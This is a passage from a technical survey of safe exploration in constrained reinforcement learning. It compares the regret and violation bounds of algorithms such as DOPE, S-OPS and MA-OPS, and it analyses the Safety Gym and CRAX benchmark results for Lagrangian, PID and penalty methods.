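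The baseline in this run is a mixture of 531 policies with an expected cost of about 22.8, which is safe by the usual definition. But 100 of those policies are the early, unsafe ones, so each time the learner falls back on the baseline, it has a 19% chance of running an episode with an expected cost of 35. This may be acceptable when the limit is on average energy use, but if the limit represents collisions, an owner might prefer to rebuild the baseline from the later episodes alone. That would require a new argument that the later policies are safe.

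When margins are small, Li and colleagues' phase has a smaller theoretical limit on violation than the search in CV-OPS. The limit is the length of the phase times $H$, so it grows as $1/\rho^2$, and halving the margin multiplies it by four, compared with sixteen for CV-OPS. This comparison covers only the dependence on $\rho$. Li and colleagues' bound on the length of the phase also contains a factor of $H^4|S|^2|A|$, which brings it to 125,000 episodes for the toy problem above if $\rho=2$, before constants and logarithms. Constants and logarithms raised the corresponding figure for Liu and colleagues' algorithm by a factor of about 3,500. Li and colleagues' phase and the CV-OPS search both allow violations only because the learner has nothing safe to start from. Zuo and Stradi's MA-OPS avoids violations by starting its search for a wide margin from a known baseline.

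## Theory when a safe policy is known at the start

When a safe baseline policy is known, the time to a first safe policy is zero. The relevant time is then how long the learner takes to find a safe policy with higher reward while running only safe policies. This time depends mostly on the baseline's safety margin $d$ and the Slater margin $\rho$, the largest safety margin any policy can achieve.

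### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

A learner estimates the reward, cost and transition probabilities of each state–action pair from its past visits. Most exploration algorithms are optimistic. They assume that a rarely tried pair is as rewarding as the data allow, so they try it and find out whether it is. The same optimism about costs would lead the learner to use unsafe policies. Algorithms that guarantee zero violation are therefore optimistic about reward but pessimistic about cost.

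OptPess-LP, which Liu and colleagues designed for this setting, adds a surcharge to each estimated cost $\hat c$:

$$\bar c(s,a)=\hat c(s,a)+(1+H|S|)\sqrt{\frac{Z}{n(s,a)}},$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of visits to the pair at that step of the episode and $Z$ grows with the logarithm of the run's length. With high probability, a policy's surcharged total is no lower than its true expected cost, so the learner can certify any policy whose surcharged total is at most $b$. It then runs the certified policy with the highest optimistic reward.

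Early on, the surcharges are so large that even the baseline fails the test. Because the baseline is known to be safe, the learner runs it until its surcharged total falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the threshold $b$. If $b=10$ and the baseline costs 6, the midpoint is 8, so the overestimate must shrink to 2. If the baseline costs 9, the midpoint is 9.5, so the overestimate must shrink to 0.5. Errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes, so cutting the error to a quarter takes about 16 times as many episodes. The length of this opening phase therefore grows as $1/d^2$, where $d$ is the gap between the baseline's true cost and the threshold.

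Pessimism also affects learning after the opening phase. The best safe policy often costs nearly $b$, so it fails the test for a long time. The proof deals with this by considering a mixture that follows the baseline in most episodes and the best policy in the rest. Such a mixture passes much earlier, and its share of the best policy grows as data accumulate. It earns less than the best policy, so Liu and colleagues enlarge the optimistic reward bonus to make up the difference. With a small margin, less of the best policy fits into the mixture and the bonus has to be larger, in proportion to $1/d$. Over $K$ episodes, the regret is of order

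$$\frac{H^3}{d}\sqrt{|S|^3|A|K},$$

plus a term that grows at most logarithmically with the length of the run.

DOPE, the algorithm of Bura and colleagues, is optimistic about transitions as well. It assumes the most favourable transition probabilities that are compatible with the data. A policy may therefore have a higher cost under the true transitions than under the assumed ones, but Bura and colleagues prove that the increase is at most the part of the cost surcharge that accounts for uncertainty about transitions. DOPE runs its baseline for a fixed number of episodes, of order $H^4|S|^2|A|/d^2$, and its regret bound is smaller than that of OptPess-LP by a factor of $\sqrt{|S|}$. According to Zuo and Stradi, a successor called DOPE+, by Yu and colleagues (2025), reduces the factor $H^3$ in the main term of the bound to $H^{5/2}$ but keeps the $1/d$ and has an additional term of order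 $1/d^2$.

### DOPE in simulation

Bura and colleagues compared DOPE with OptPess-LP and with OptCMDP, an algorithm by Efroni and colleagues that allows violations. They used three small simulated tasks and averaged 20 runs of each algorithm. In one task, the agent moves around a ring of three states. In another, it chooses between fast and slow service to keep a video buffer from running empty. The expected number of uses of the fast service can be at most 5 in 10 steps. In the third, the agent orders stock for a week under a limit on total costs. Bura and colleagues calculated regret and cumulative violation from each policy's true expected values rather than observed totals.

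DOPE and OptPess-LP had zero cumulative violation in all three tasks, while OptCMDP exceeded the limit in all three. DOPE's regret grew linearly while it ran the baseline, then grew roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. OptPess-LP ran the baseline for much longer, and in the stock task its regret growth never slowed during the run. OptCMDP had lower regret than DOPE in that task, as expected of an algorithm that doesn't have to stay within the limit while learning.

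The comparison does not isolate the effect of DOPE's extra optimism, because the algorithms also measure uncertainty differently. Bura and colleagues ran each algorithm with the formulas from its original paper. DOPE's surcharge for transitions shrinks as $1/n$ wherever the next state is certain, which is always the case in the ring task. The surcharge in OptPess-LP shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and carries the factor $1+H|S|$, which alone makes it large. In the last section's toy problem (5 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode, a margin of 2 and a 5% failure probability), the OptPess-LP formula keeps the learner on its baseline for about 7 million episodes in a run of 10 million. DOPE's tighter uncertainty estimates alone might explain much of its advantage.

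The baselines' costs were also well below the threshold. The paper gives them as 20% of the threshold in some places and 10% in others, so $d$ was 80% to 90% of $b$. In the ring and streaming tasks, the lowest-cost policy has zero cost, so the largest possible margin is $b$, and the baseline already had most of it. The main comparison therefore doesn't test a baseline just under the threshold, which is the hardest case in theory.

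When Bura and colleagues tested DOPE with less cautious baselines, its regret was slightly lower, even though the bound grows as $d$ shrinks. Regret probably fell because a less cautious baseline also earns more reward while the learner is running it, an effect the bound doesn't include.

### Mixing the baseline with a candidate

During their opening phase, OptPess-LP and DOPE learn only from what the baseline does, and it may visit few states. S-OPS, which Stradi and colleagues introduced alongside CV-OPS, tries new policies from the start. Each episode works as follows:

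1. The learner picks a candidate policy that looks good on past rewards and would be safe if costs were as low as the data allow.
2. It computes $w$, an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost, from the highest costs and least favourable transitions that the data allow.
3. If $w\le b$, it runs the candidate. Otherwise it tosses a weighted coin, runs the baseline with probability $\lambda$ and the candidate with probability $1-\lambda$, and follows the chosen policy to the end of the episode.

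The coin's weight makes the cost bound of the mixture exactly equal to the threshold. If the baseline costs at most $c_0$, then

$$\lambda c_0+(1-\lambda)w=b,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad 1-\lambda=\frac{b-c_0}{w-c_0}=\frac{d}{w-c_0}.$$

Let $b=10$ and $w=18$. With a baseline cost of 6, the candidate's share is $4/12$, so it runs in a third of the episodes on average. The expected cost is then at most $\tfrac23\cdot 6+\tfrac13\cdot 18=10$. With a baseline cost of 9, the share falls to $1/9$, because each candidate episode may exceed the limit by 8 and each baseline episode is only 1 below it.

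As the learner gathers data, $w$ moves closer to the candidate's true cost and the share rises:

| Cost bound of the candidate | Candidate's share, baseline cost 6 | Candidate's share, baseline cost 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| 14 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| 12 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 11 | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| 10 or less | 1 | 1 |

As with Learner D's coin toss, every episode is safe under the usual definition. But if the candidate's true cost is 18 and the baseline's is 6, the machine runs an episode with an expected cost of 18 a third of the time.

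Exploration can also raise total cost without any violation. In the example with a baseline cost of 6, mixing raises the expected cost per episode to as much as 10, so the total cost of exploration could be two-thirds higher than if the learner had kept to its baseline. With a baseline cost of 9, it could be only a ninth higher. A wide margin speeds up exploration precisely because it lets the learner incur more extra cost per episode.

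The mixing rule also explains how regret depends on the margin. Rearranging it gives

$$\lambda=\frac{(1-\lambda)(w-b)}{d}.$$

The left-hand side is the share of episodes in which the learner runs the baseline. On the right, $w-b$ is at most the learner's uncertainty about the candidate's cost, and $1-\lambda$ is the chance that the learner runs the candidate and reduces that uncertainty. The sum of $(1-\lambda)(w-b)$ over the run grows only as $\sqrt K$, so the learner runs the baseline in about $\sqrt K/d$ episodes.

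Stradi and colleagues had proved a weaker bound of order $\sqrt K/d^2$ for margins below 1. They bounded the uncertainty without the weight $1-\lambda$ and then accounted separately for how rarely the candidate runs, which in effect counted the small margin twice. Zuo and Stradi kept the weight and removed the extra factor of $1/d$, which improves the bound tenfold when $d=0.1$.

### Finding a wider margin first

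A baseline just under the limit slows S-OPS down for the whole run, even if much safer policies exist. MA-OPS, which Zuo and Stradi published in October 2026, first looks for a policy with a wide margin and then gives it to S-OPS as a new baseline. The learner doesn't know $\rho$, so it can't tell directly when a margin is wide enough. It works with two estimates:

- An optimistic estimate $\overline\rho$ is the widest margin that any policy could have if costs and transitions were as favourable as the data allow. With high probability, it is at least $\rho$.
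- A pessimistic estimate $\underline\rho=b-w$ is the margin that the policy behind the optimistic estimate has even in the worst case.

During the search, the learner runs a mixture of its candidate and the original baseline, using the S-OPS rule, so every episode is safe. The search ends when either the original baseline's margin or the pessimistic estimate is at least $\overline\rho/2$. Since $\overline\rho\ge\rho$, the policy that the learner keeps has a margin of at least $\rho/2$.

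Suppose $b=10$ and the baseline costs 9. Early in the search, the optimistic estimate of the margin might be 7 and the candidate's cost bound 18. Neither stopping condition holds, so the candidate runs in one out of nine episodes on average. Later, the optimistic estimate might be 5 and the candidate's cost bound 7. The pessimistic margin is then 3, more than half of 5, so the search ends. With this new baseline, a policy with a cost bound of 18 could run in 3 out of 11 episodes instead of one out of nine.

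Zuo and Stradi prove that the search takes on the order of $1/(d\rho)$ episodes, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem. About $1/\rho^2$ episodes run a candidate, whatever the value of $d$. The rest run the baseline to make the candidate runs safe on average. If $d$ is a tenth of $\rho$, about nine in ten episodes in these bounds go to the baseline.

This lets us compare searches with and without violations. Li and colleagues' search for a baseline, which starts with no safe policy, has a bound of order $1/\rho^2$. Both bounds have the same factor for problem size as the bound on DOPE's opening phase, once we adjust for the different ways of counting states. The table uses the toy problem with $d=0.1$ and $\rho=1$.

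| Phase | Order of the bound | Episodes, before constants and logarithms | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' search | $H^4\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert/\rho^2$ | 500,000 | Allowed |
| MA-OPS search | $H^4\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert/(d\rho)$ | 5 million | None |
| DOPE's opening baseline runs | $H^4\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert/d^2$ | 50 million | None |

On these bounds, a search without violations takes $\rho/d$ times as long as one that allows them, which is ten times as long here. If the baseline already has the widest possible margin, the two searches take equally long. The table compares upper bounds, so actual searches could be much shorter and the ratio could differ.

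After the search, the regret depends on the wider margin. In total it is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt K}{\rho}+\frac{1}{d\rho},$$

compared with $\sqrt K/d$ for S-OPS. For $K=1{,}000{,}000$, $d=0.1$ and $\rho=1$, S-OPS has $1{,}000/0.1=10{,}000$ and MA-OPS has $1{,}000+10=1{,}010$, without constants, logarithms or problem size.

Dividing regret by the number of episodes gives the average reward lost per episode, which roughly indicates how soon the learner's policies become good. For S-OPS, the average loss would fall to 0.1 when $1/(0.1\sqrt K)=0.1$, which takes 10,000 episodes. MA-OPS would need about 260. These figures show how the bounds scale, not how long real training takes. For the toy problem, the bound on the length of the MA-OPS search alone exceeds a million episodes.

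### A lower bound for every safe learner

Zuo and Stradi also show that the dependence on $K$, $d$ and $\rho$ cannot be improved, except by logarithmic factors. Their lower bound applies to any algorithm that, with high probability, runs only safe policies. For any $d\le\rho\le 1/8$ and $K\ge 1/(d\rho)$, there is a one-step task with three actions in which, with probability at least 5/8, such an algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt K/\rho+1/(d\rho)$. This range excludes the example with $\rho=1$.

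The term $1/(d\rho)$ comes from a pair of tasks that the learner can't tell apart at first. Suppose the cost threshold is 0.5 and the baseline action has a cost of 0.49 and a low reward. Two other actions have high rewards. One has a cost of 0.4 and the other 0.8, but the learner doesn't know which is which. Here $d=0.01$ and $\rho=0.1$.

A policy that is safe in both cases can give the two new actions a combined probability of at most $1/11$. If it splits this equally, its expected cost is

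$$\tfrac{1}{22}(0.4)+\tfrac{1}{22}(0.8)+\tfrac{20}{22}(0.49)=0.5.$$

The policy is unsafe in at least one of the two cases if the combined probability is any higher. In general, the learner can try a new action in a fraction of about $d/\rho$ of its episodes. The costs of the two actions differ by a multiple of $\rho$, so the learner needs on the order of $1/\rho^2$ trials to tell them apart. It therefore needs about $1/\rho^2\times\rho/d=1/(d\rho)$ episodes, nearly all of which earn the baseline's low reward.

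The term $\sqrt K/\rho$ remains even when the baseline has the widest possible margin. Suppose a high-reward action costs either exactly $b$ or $b+1/\sqrt K$. The difference is too small to detect reliably in $K$ episodes, so a safe learner has to allow for the higher cost. It can do this by running a lower-cost action with probability about $1/(\rho\sqrt K)$. For $K=1{,}000{,}000$ and $\rho=0.1$, this is 1% of episodes, or 10,000 episodes. If the high-reward action was in fact safe, the learner gave up the extra reward in those episodes unnecessarily.

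### How small the price of safety can be

Some results make safe exploration look much less demanding than this. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies linear CMDPs, in which a fixed number of features describes each state–action pair and the values are linear in those features. This lets a learner generalise across a very large number of states. The paper's algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, runs the baseline only when its uncertainty about the baseline's own cost is large compared with $d$. Each such run reduces that uncertainty, so these runs can't be frequent.

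For one-step tasks, Kitamura and colleagues prove that the number of episodes that use the baseline grows only with logarithms of the total number of episodes, and they extend the approach to full linear CMDPs. Their bound less than triples when the total rises from 1,000 episodes to a million. As in OptPess-LP, the learner can stop using the baseline early because policies close to the baseline pass the pessimistic test once the learner is sure of the baseline's cost.

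However, regret can still be high even when the learner rarely runs the baseline. The bound on baseline runs still contains $1/d^2$, and the regret bound still has a main term proportional to $\sqrt K/d$. After the learner stops running the baseline, it keeps running overly cautious policies because better ones haven't yet passed the test. DOPE's opening phase also grows only logarithmically with the length of the run. The main advance is that regret and computing time no longer depend on the number of states.

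*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* studies a learner that first explores without any reward and must then be able to compute a nearly optimal policy for any reward it receives later. The learner knows the costs and a safe baseline policy, but not the transitions. The algorithm, SWEET, repeatedly runs whichever policy has the greatest model uncertainty among those certified as safe, and stops when this maximum uncertainty is small.

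The learner must also predict the effects of policies it is not allowed to run, since a later task can have a different limit. It learns about them through safe mixtures. A mixture that follows an unsafe policy in one episode out of ten visits that policy's states a tenth as often. If the model's error bound for the mixture is 0.01, the error for the unsafe policy is therefore at most 0.1. A wider margin lets a safe mixture follow the unsafe policy in a larger share of episodes.

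Without a safety limit, exploring to accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $H|S|^2|A|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With a limit during exploration only, the bound becomes

$$\frac{H|S|^2|A|}{\rho^2}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{d^2}\right),$$

in units where an episode costs at most 1. The claim of "nearly no additional" samples treats the margins as constants. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, $\rho=0.5$ and $d=0.1$, the second expression is 5 times the first. With $\rho=0.1$ it is 125 times as large, and with $\rho=0.1$ and $d=0.01$ it is 2,600 times as large. In the version for large state spaces, a small $d$ also multiplies the main term instead of only adding to it. The result does show that the required number of episodes grows no faster with the desired accuracy when exploration must be safe.

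### When checking safety adds samples

Results are less favourable for best-arm identification, the task of finding the best of several actions from noisy trials. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) considers a trial of several drugs. A dose $a$ of drug $i$ has an average effect of $a\theta_i$ and an average toxicity of $a\mu_i$, which must stay below a limit $\gamma$. The experimenter knows a safe starting dose for each drug and wants to identify the drug with the largest effect at its highest safe dose. For drug $i$, that dose is $\gamma/\mu_i$ and its average effect is $\gamma\theta_i/\mu_i$.

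Write $r_i=\theta_i/\mu_i$ for the effect of drug $i$ per unit of toxicity, and $r_{\text{best}}$ for the same ratio for the best drug. Let $\Delta_i$ be the amount by which drug $i$ falls short of the best drug. If doses have no upper limit apart from toxicity, the expected number of trials is at least of order

$$\sum_{i\ \text{not best}}\frac{1+r_{\text{best}}^2+r_i^2}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

If safety were not a concern, the numerator would be 1. The other two terms come from having to learn each drug's limit.

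In one simulated setting, the best drug has a safe effect of 1 and the runner-up 0.6. The runner-up's ordinary term is $1/0.4^2=6.25$, and the need to locate the limit raises the full term to $2.36/0.4^2=14.75$. If both drugs were ten times as effective but equally toxic, the ordinary term would fall to about 0.06 but the full term only to about 8.6, so almost all the trials would go towards locating the limit.

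The learner needs these extra trials because the answer depends on where the safety limit is. The lower bound holds even for a learner that may use any safe dose from the first trial, without knowing which doses are safe. Wang and colleagues' algorithm, SafeBAI-Linear, starts from the known safe doses and raises each one only to levels it can certify as safe from the data. The number of trials it needs is close to the lower bound, and its caution adds only lower-order terms.

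Caution takes more trials if effect and toxicity rise nonlinearly with the dose. The learner then can't predict the effect at the limit from lower doses, so it can't rule out a drug without testing a dose slightly above the limit. Wang and colleagues allow an excess of up to $\epsilon_{\text{safe}}$, and part of their time bound grows as $1/\epsilon_{\text{safe}}^2$, so halving the permitted excess quadruples that part. In simulations of this case with up to 20 drugs, their algorithm needed about half as many trials as SafeOpt, an earlier method that tests only points its statistical model certifies as safe. SafeOpt has no rule for when to stop and name the best drug, so Wang and colleagues had to add one.

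Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, drop the safety requirement during learning and require only that the final choice be within $\varepsilon$ of safe and within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe option. The bound for their algorithm, BESIDE, still has separate terms for checking safety and comparing rewards. The learner doesn't need an exact safety check for an option with low reward or an exact reward estimate for one that is clearly unsafe, but it always has to check that the best option is safe. This takes on the order of 100 samples if that option lies 0.1 below the safety limit and 10,000 if it lies 0.01 below, unless the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is large enough to end the check sooner.

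The results fit together once one compares their assumptions:

| Algorithm | Costs known in advance? | What must be safe during learning | Effect of safety in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPSE-LCMDP | No | Expected cost of every policy | Few baseline runs, but regret proportional to $1/d$ |
| SWEET (few states) | Yes | Expected cost of every policy | Factor $1/\rho^2$ and a term in $1/d^2$ |
| SafeBAI-Linear | No | Every single dose | Extra trials to locate the limit |
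| BESIDE | No | Nothing | Extra samples to check safety |

SWEET is given the costs, so the transition model it has to learn anyway is enough to determine which policies are safe. The drug trial has no such model, and the learner must measure toxicity separately. Even without a safety limit, preparing for every possible reward requires the learner to explore everything it can reach, so safety adds little to learn. Picking one drug, however, can take few trials if the effects are clearly different, and most of the trials may then be needed to establish safety.

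Mixing is possible only when the limit applies to an average. OPSE-LCMDP, SWEET, S-OPS and MA-OPS can use it because an occasional episode may exceed the limit as long as the expected value stays within it. In the drug trial, every dose must be safe on its own, so the learner can't offset a toxic dose with harmless ones. The learner can explore safely only because toxicity at low doses predicts toxicity at higher ones.

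## Simulation benchmarks of methods without exploration guarantees

Most algorithms in the last two sections keep separate counts for every state–action pair. This is impossible for a simulated humanoid that receives 376 sensor readings at each step, because the readings vary continuously. For tasks like this, researchers use neural networks as policies. The usual methods for enforcing a limit on these policies have no exploration guarantee, so researchers can only find out how much harm they do during training by measuring it.

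### How learners respond to a broken limit

The simplest way to discourage unsafe behaviour is to subtract a fixed multiple of its cost from the reward. VentureBeat (2019) quotes an analogy from OpenAI in which an agent is paid for each trip and fined for each collision. If the pay is high enough, a fixed fine may not change the agent's behaviour. The alternative is to choose an acceptable collision rate and adjust the fine until the agent meets it.

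Lagrangian methods do this automatically through their weight $\lambda$ on cost. After each batch of episodes, the learner measures the average cost $\hat J_k$ and changes the weight:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\ \lambda_k+\eta(\hat J_k-b)\}.$$

The weight usually starts at or near zero, so at first the learner largely ignores cost. It then rises only by the rate $\eta$ times the measured excess. If safe behaviour pays off only once the weight reaches some level $w^*$, a learner that starts at $\lambda=0$ must first accumulate

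$$\sum_k\big[\hat J_k-b\big]_+\ \ge\ \frac{w^*}{\eta}.$$

With $w^*=2$ and $\eta=0.01$, the batches must exceed the threshold by a total of 200 before the learner has any incentive to be safe. A higher $\eta$ lowers this total but can make the weight overshoot.

PID-Lagrangian methods reduce the overshoot by using proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control, a standard controller design. The integral part is the slowly accumulating weight $\lambda$. The proportional part adds $K_p(\hat J_k-b)$, which responds immediately to the current excess, and the derivative part responds to how fast the cost is rising.

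A made-up learner shows what the proportional part does. Let $b=25$ and $\eta=0.02$, and let the first policy have a cost of 40. Each update changes the policy's cost by $4(1-w)$, where $w$ is the total weight on cost, so cost rises when $w$ is below 1 and falls when $w$ is above 1. The table covers the first 40 policies and leaves out the derivative part.

| Proportional gain $K_p$ | First safe policy | Highest cost | Cumulative violation |
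|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain Lagrangian) | 9th | 44.2 | 217.7 |
| 0.1 | 10th | 40.0 | 52.9 |
| 0.2 | None | 40.0 | 49.5 |

With the plain method, the cost is already above the threshold but keeps rising at first because the weight is still below 1. By the time the cost falls below the threshold, the weight has grown to 2.35. The cost then drops to about 6, the weight returns to zero, and the cost rises again, so policies 21 to 31 are also unsafe. With $K_p=0.1$, the first safe policy arrives one update later, but the cumulative violation is only a quarter as large, and later policies exceed the threshold by less than 0.01 if at all. With $K_p=0.2$, the learner does the least harm of the three but never has a safe policy, because the cost approaches the threshold from above without reaching it.

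Tomilin and colleagues built versions of these methods for their benchmark, CRAX, on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy in small steps. PPOLag is the Lagrangian version and PPOPID is the PID-Lagrangian one. Both measure the excess per step, so an episode of 1,000 steps that exceeds the threshold by 10 has an excess of 0.01. PPOLag then raises its weight by 0.03 per update while the excess lasts. PPOPID, with a proportional gain of 10, immediately adds 0.1 to its weight, while its integral part grows by only 0.0001 per update.

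P3O, a penalty method, adjusts its penalty weight based on whether the limit is broken, not by how much. In CRAX, the weight starts at 0.01 and is multiplied by 1.1 to increase it or 0.9 to decrease it. The weight therefore takes 49 unsafe updates in a row to reach 1, whether each episode exceeds the limit by 1 or by 1,000.

FOCOPS, a trust-region method, also has an adjustable weight on cost, which starts at 0.1, and it limits how far each update can move the policy. The limit is needed because the learner predicts the effect of an update using data from the old policy, and such predictions are reliable only for similar policies. Small updates make sudden jumps in cost less likely, but they don't make the initial policy safe, and they can slow the return from an unsafe policy to a safe one.

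There is a theorem behind this idea, but it is too weak to give a practical guarantee. As Mani and colleagues restate it, the gap between the predicted and actual effect of an update is at most

$$\alpha\,\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max|A|.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies in any state, $\gamma$ is the factor by which the objective discounts each later step, and $A$ is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state. For $\gamma=0.99$, the fraction in the middle is 39,600, so a useful bound requires extremely small updates. Algorithms can't compute the largest divergence over all states, so they limit the average instead. An update can then satisfy the limit while changing the policy a lot in a rarely visited, possibly dangerous state.

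*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) tries to control the cost of exploration more directly. Its method, COX-Q, starts with an exploratory change to the policy's action. If the full change would push the expected cost above the threshold, COX-Q shrinks it until the predicted violation is zero or as small as possible. It also adjusts the maximum size of the change according to recent observed costs. However, the prediction comes from a neural network that is still learning. According to the paper, the method doesn't effectively control the cost of collecting data when this network is unreliable, especially early in training.

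### Safety Gym and the cost rate

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks for comparing how well algorithms avoid costly mistakes while they learn. It has 18 benchmark environments, each with a reward and separate costs, and a new random layout in every episode so that agents can't memorise a safe route. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommended reporting the final policy's reward, the final policy's cost, and the cost rate over training:

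$$\text{cost rate}=\frac{\text{total cost during training}}{\text{total steps during training}}.$$

Earlier papers compared training curves by eye, looking for fewer or smaller spikes above the limit, or counted visits to unsafe states. Ray and colleagues argued for a measure that covers everything the agent did during training, rather than separate test runs. Exploration can be turned off in a test run, which can make the learner look safer than it was.

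For a fixed number of steps, the cost rate ranks learners in the same order as total exploration cost, so it can also be low despite many violations. With episodes of 1,000 steps, Learner B from the first section would have a cost rate of 0.019 even though 60 of its episodes were unsafe. That is well below 0.025, the rate that corresponds to its threshold.

Ray and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a trust-region method, performed poorly compared with Lagrangian methods. CPO calculates its penalty weight from scratch at every update, so it doesn't have to wait for the weight to build up, but this evidently wasn't enough to make it the better method.

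Many later comparisons left out the cost rate and reported only the reward and cost of the final policy.

### The CRAX tasks

The main results in CRAX also describe final policies, but Tomilin and colleagues add two measures of what happened during training. They trained each method for 500 million steps on eight tasks, with $b=25$ per episode and ten random seeds (independent repetitions). The maximum episode length ranges from 200 to 2,000 steps, depending on the task.

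The next table gives the final policies' average cost per episode at the easiest of three difficulty levels. Plain PPO ignores costs, so its column is a baseline for how much the cost limit changes the results.

| Task | What causes cost | PPO | PPOLag | PPOPID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | Entering hazard zones | 100.4 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 25.2 | 25.1 |
| Point Push | Entering hazard zones while pushing a block | 227.7 | 17.6 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 24.4 |
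| Point Circle | Leaving the arena | 45.0 | 25.3 | 21.8 | 29.0 | 32.5 |
| Reacher Reach | Moving a robot arm over hazards | 84.8 | 23.9 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| Humanoid Velocity | Moving faster than 1.41 m/s | 1,153.0 | 12.0 | 14.3 | 19.3 | 3.1 |
| Humanoid Height | Rising above 1.30 m | 20.2 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| Spider Lift | Putting restricted feet on the floor | 59.5 | 9.6 | 12.4 | 12.1 | 1.6 |
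| Walker Pathway | Stepping in hazard zones or falling | 15.0 | 16.6 | 12.6 | 16.2 | 6.2 |

Even PPO stays within the limit on Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, so those tasks don't show how methods handle a binding limit. On Point Goal, all four constrained methods finish within 0.2 of the threshold. These results are averages over a finite number of test episodes, so a difference between 24.9 and 25.1 is weak evidence that one policy is safe and another is not.

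### What CRAX measured during training

The first training measure is reward efficiency. If $\hat R(t)$ is the average reward per episode after $t$ steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$, then

$$\text{RewEff}=\frac{\bar R}{R_{\max}},\qquad\text{where}\qquad \bar R=\frac{\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\hat R(t)\,dt}{T_1-T_0}.$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average reward over all of training, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest final reward among the compared methods on the task, excluding plain PPO. A method's final reward is its average reward over the last tenth of training.

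The second measure is the average excess over the threshold, as a fraction of the threshold. With $\hat C(t)$ for the average cost per episode after $t$ steps,

$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{b(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\{\hat C(t)-b,\,0\}\,dt.$$

If a learner's episodes cost 75 for the first tenth of training and 20 after that, its CumViol is $0.1\times 50/25=0.2$.

Dividing by $T_1-T_0$ makes the harm look small. A CumViol of 1 means an average excess of 25 per episode. If every episode lasts 2,000 steps, a run of 500 million steps contains 250,000 episodes, so the total excess is 6.25 million.

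The measure can also miss short violations. CRAX logs average reward and cost once every million steps, which is 500 full episodes in the longest tasks and 5,000 in the shortest. Averaging within each interval lets episodes under the cost limit offset those over it before the formula takes the positive part, so the true cumulative violation may be higher.

Tomilin and colleagues calculated reward efficiency and cumulative violation for four methods at the easiest level. P3O had the highest mean reward efficiency, at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPOLag and 0.48 for PPOPID. It also had the highest cumulative violation on every task except Point Circle, though it tied at zero on Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway. On Humanoid Velocity, its average excess over the threshold was larger than the threshold itself.

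The way P3O adjusts its weight may explain this. On Humanoid Velocity, an agent that moved as fast as unconstrained PPO would exceed the limit by about 1,128 per episode. That excess would raise PPOLag's weight by about 1.7 in one update, while P3O's weight would need 54 updates to rise from 0.01 to 1.7. However, the two weights may affect the policy differently, and no experiment in CRAX isolates this cause.

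PPOPID had less cumulative violation than PPOLag on every task where either had any, as expected if the proportional term damps the overshoot. PPOPID did not consistently learn more slowly. Its reward efficiency was higher than PPOLag's on Point Circle and Humanoid Velocity, and lower on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway.

FOCOPS was the most efficient method on Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach. On Humanoid Velocity, it was the only one of the four that never exceeded the limit, but its final reward was 228, compared with 2,443 for PPOLag. The humanoid barely learned to move forward, so it had little chance of breaking the speed limit.

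### Why reward efficiency does not give the time to a safe policy

The formula for reward efficiency does not include cost. Suppose the best final reward on a task is 80. One learner earns 80 throughout training, but its policies have a cost of 60 in the first half and 20 in the second. A second learner is safe from the first episode, and its reward rises steadily from 0 to 80. The first learner has a reward efficiency of 1.0 and the second has 0.5, even though the first takes half the run to reach a safe policy.

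P3O earned reward sooner, possibly in part by running unsafe policies, so its high score doesn't show that it found a safe policy sooner. Cumulative violation doesn't give the time to a safe policy either, since it doesn't record how long a method exceeded the limit. Tomilin and colleagues publish training curves but do not report when each method first met the limit.

The time when a learner first meets the cost limit would also be hard to interpret on some of these tasks. An untrained humanoid can barely walk, so on Humanoid Velocity it probably stays within the limit in its first episodes and exceeds it only after it learns to run. The useful time to report there is when the learner last exceeds the limit. On Point Goal, final costs are very close to the limit, so small fluctuations could take a learner across it many times.

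### How much the ranking depends on settings

The ranking might change with different settings. PPO has a clip setting that discourages large policy updates. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1, the final rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O on Point Push rose from 25–34 to 81–82, and all three overtook FOCOPS. The training measures come from runs at 0.3, so the lower efficiency of PPOLag and PPOPID may reflect a poor choice of this shared setting as much as the way they handle cost. The gap between 0.51 and 0.48 is also small, given that confidence intervals for final scores with ten seeds range from about 5% to 30% of the average, depending on the task.

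PPOLag did not consistently improve when it adjusted its weight faster than its base rate of 3. On Point Push, the final reward was 32 at the base rate, 39 at a rate of 10 and 24 at a rate of 30. On Reacher Reach, the final cost rose from 24.0 at the base rate to 28.3, above the limit, at a rate of 30. Starting P3O with a penalty weight of 0.1 instead of 0.01 reduced its final reward on Point Push from 48 to 34 but more than doubled it on Reacher Reach. These tests cover only final policies, so they don't show whether the changes reduced early violations.

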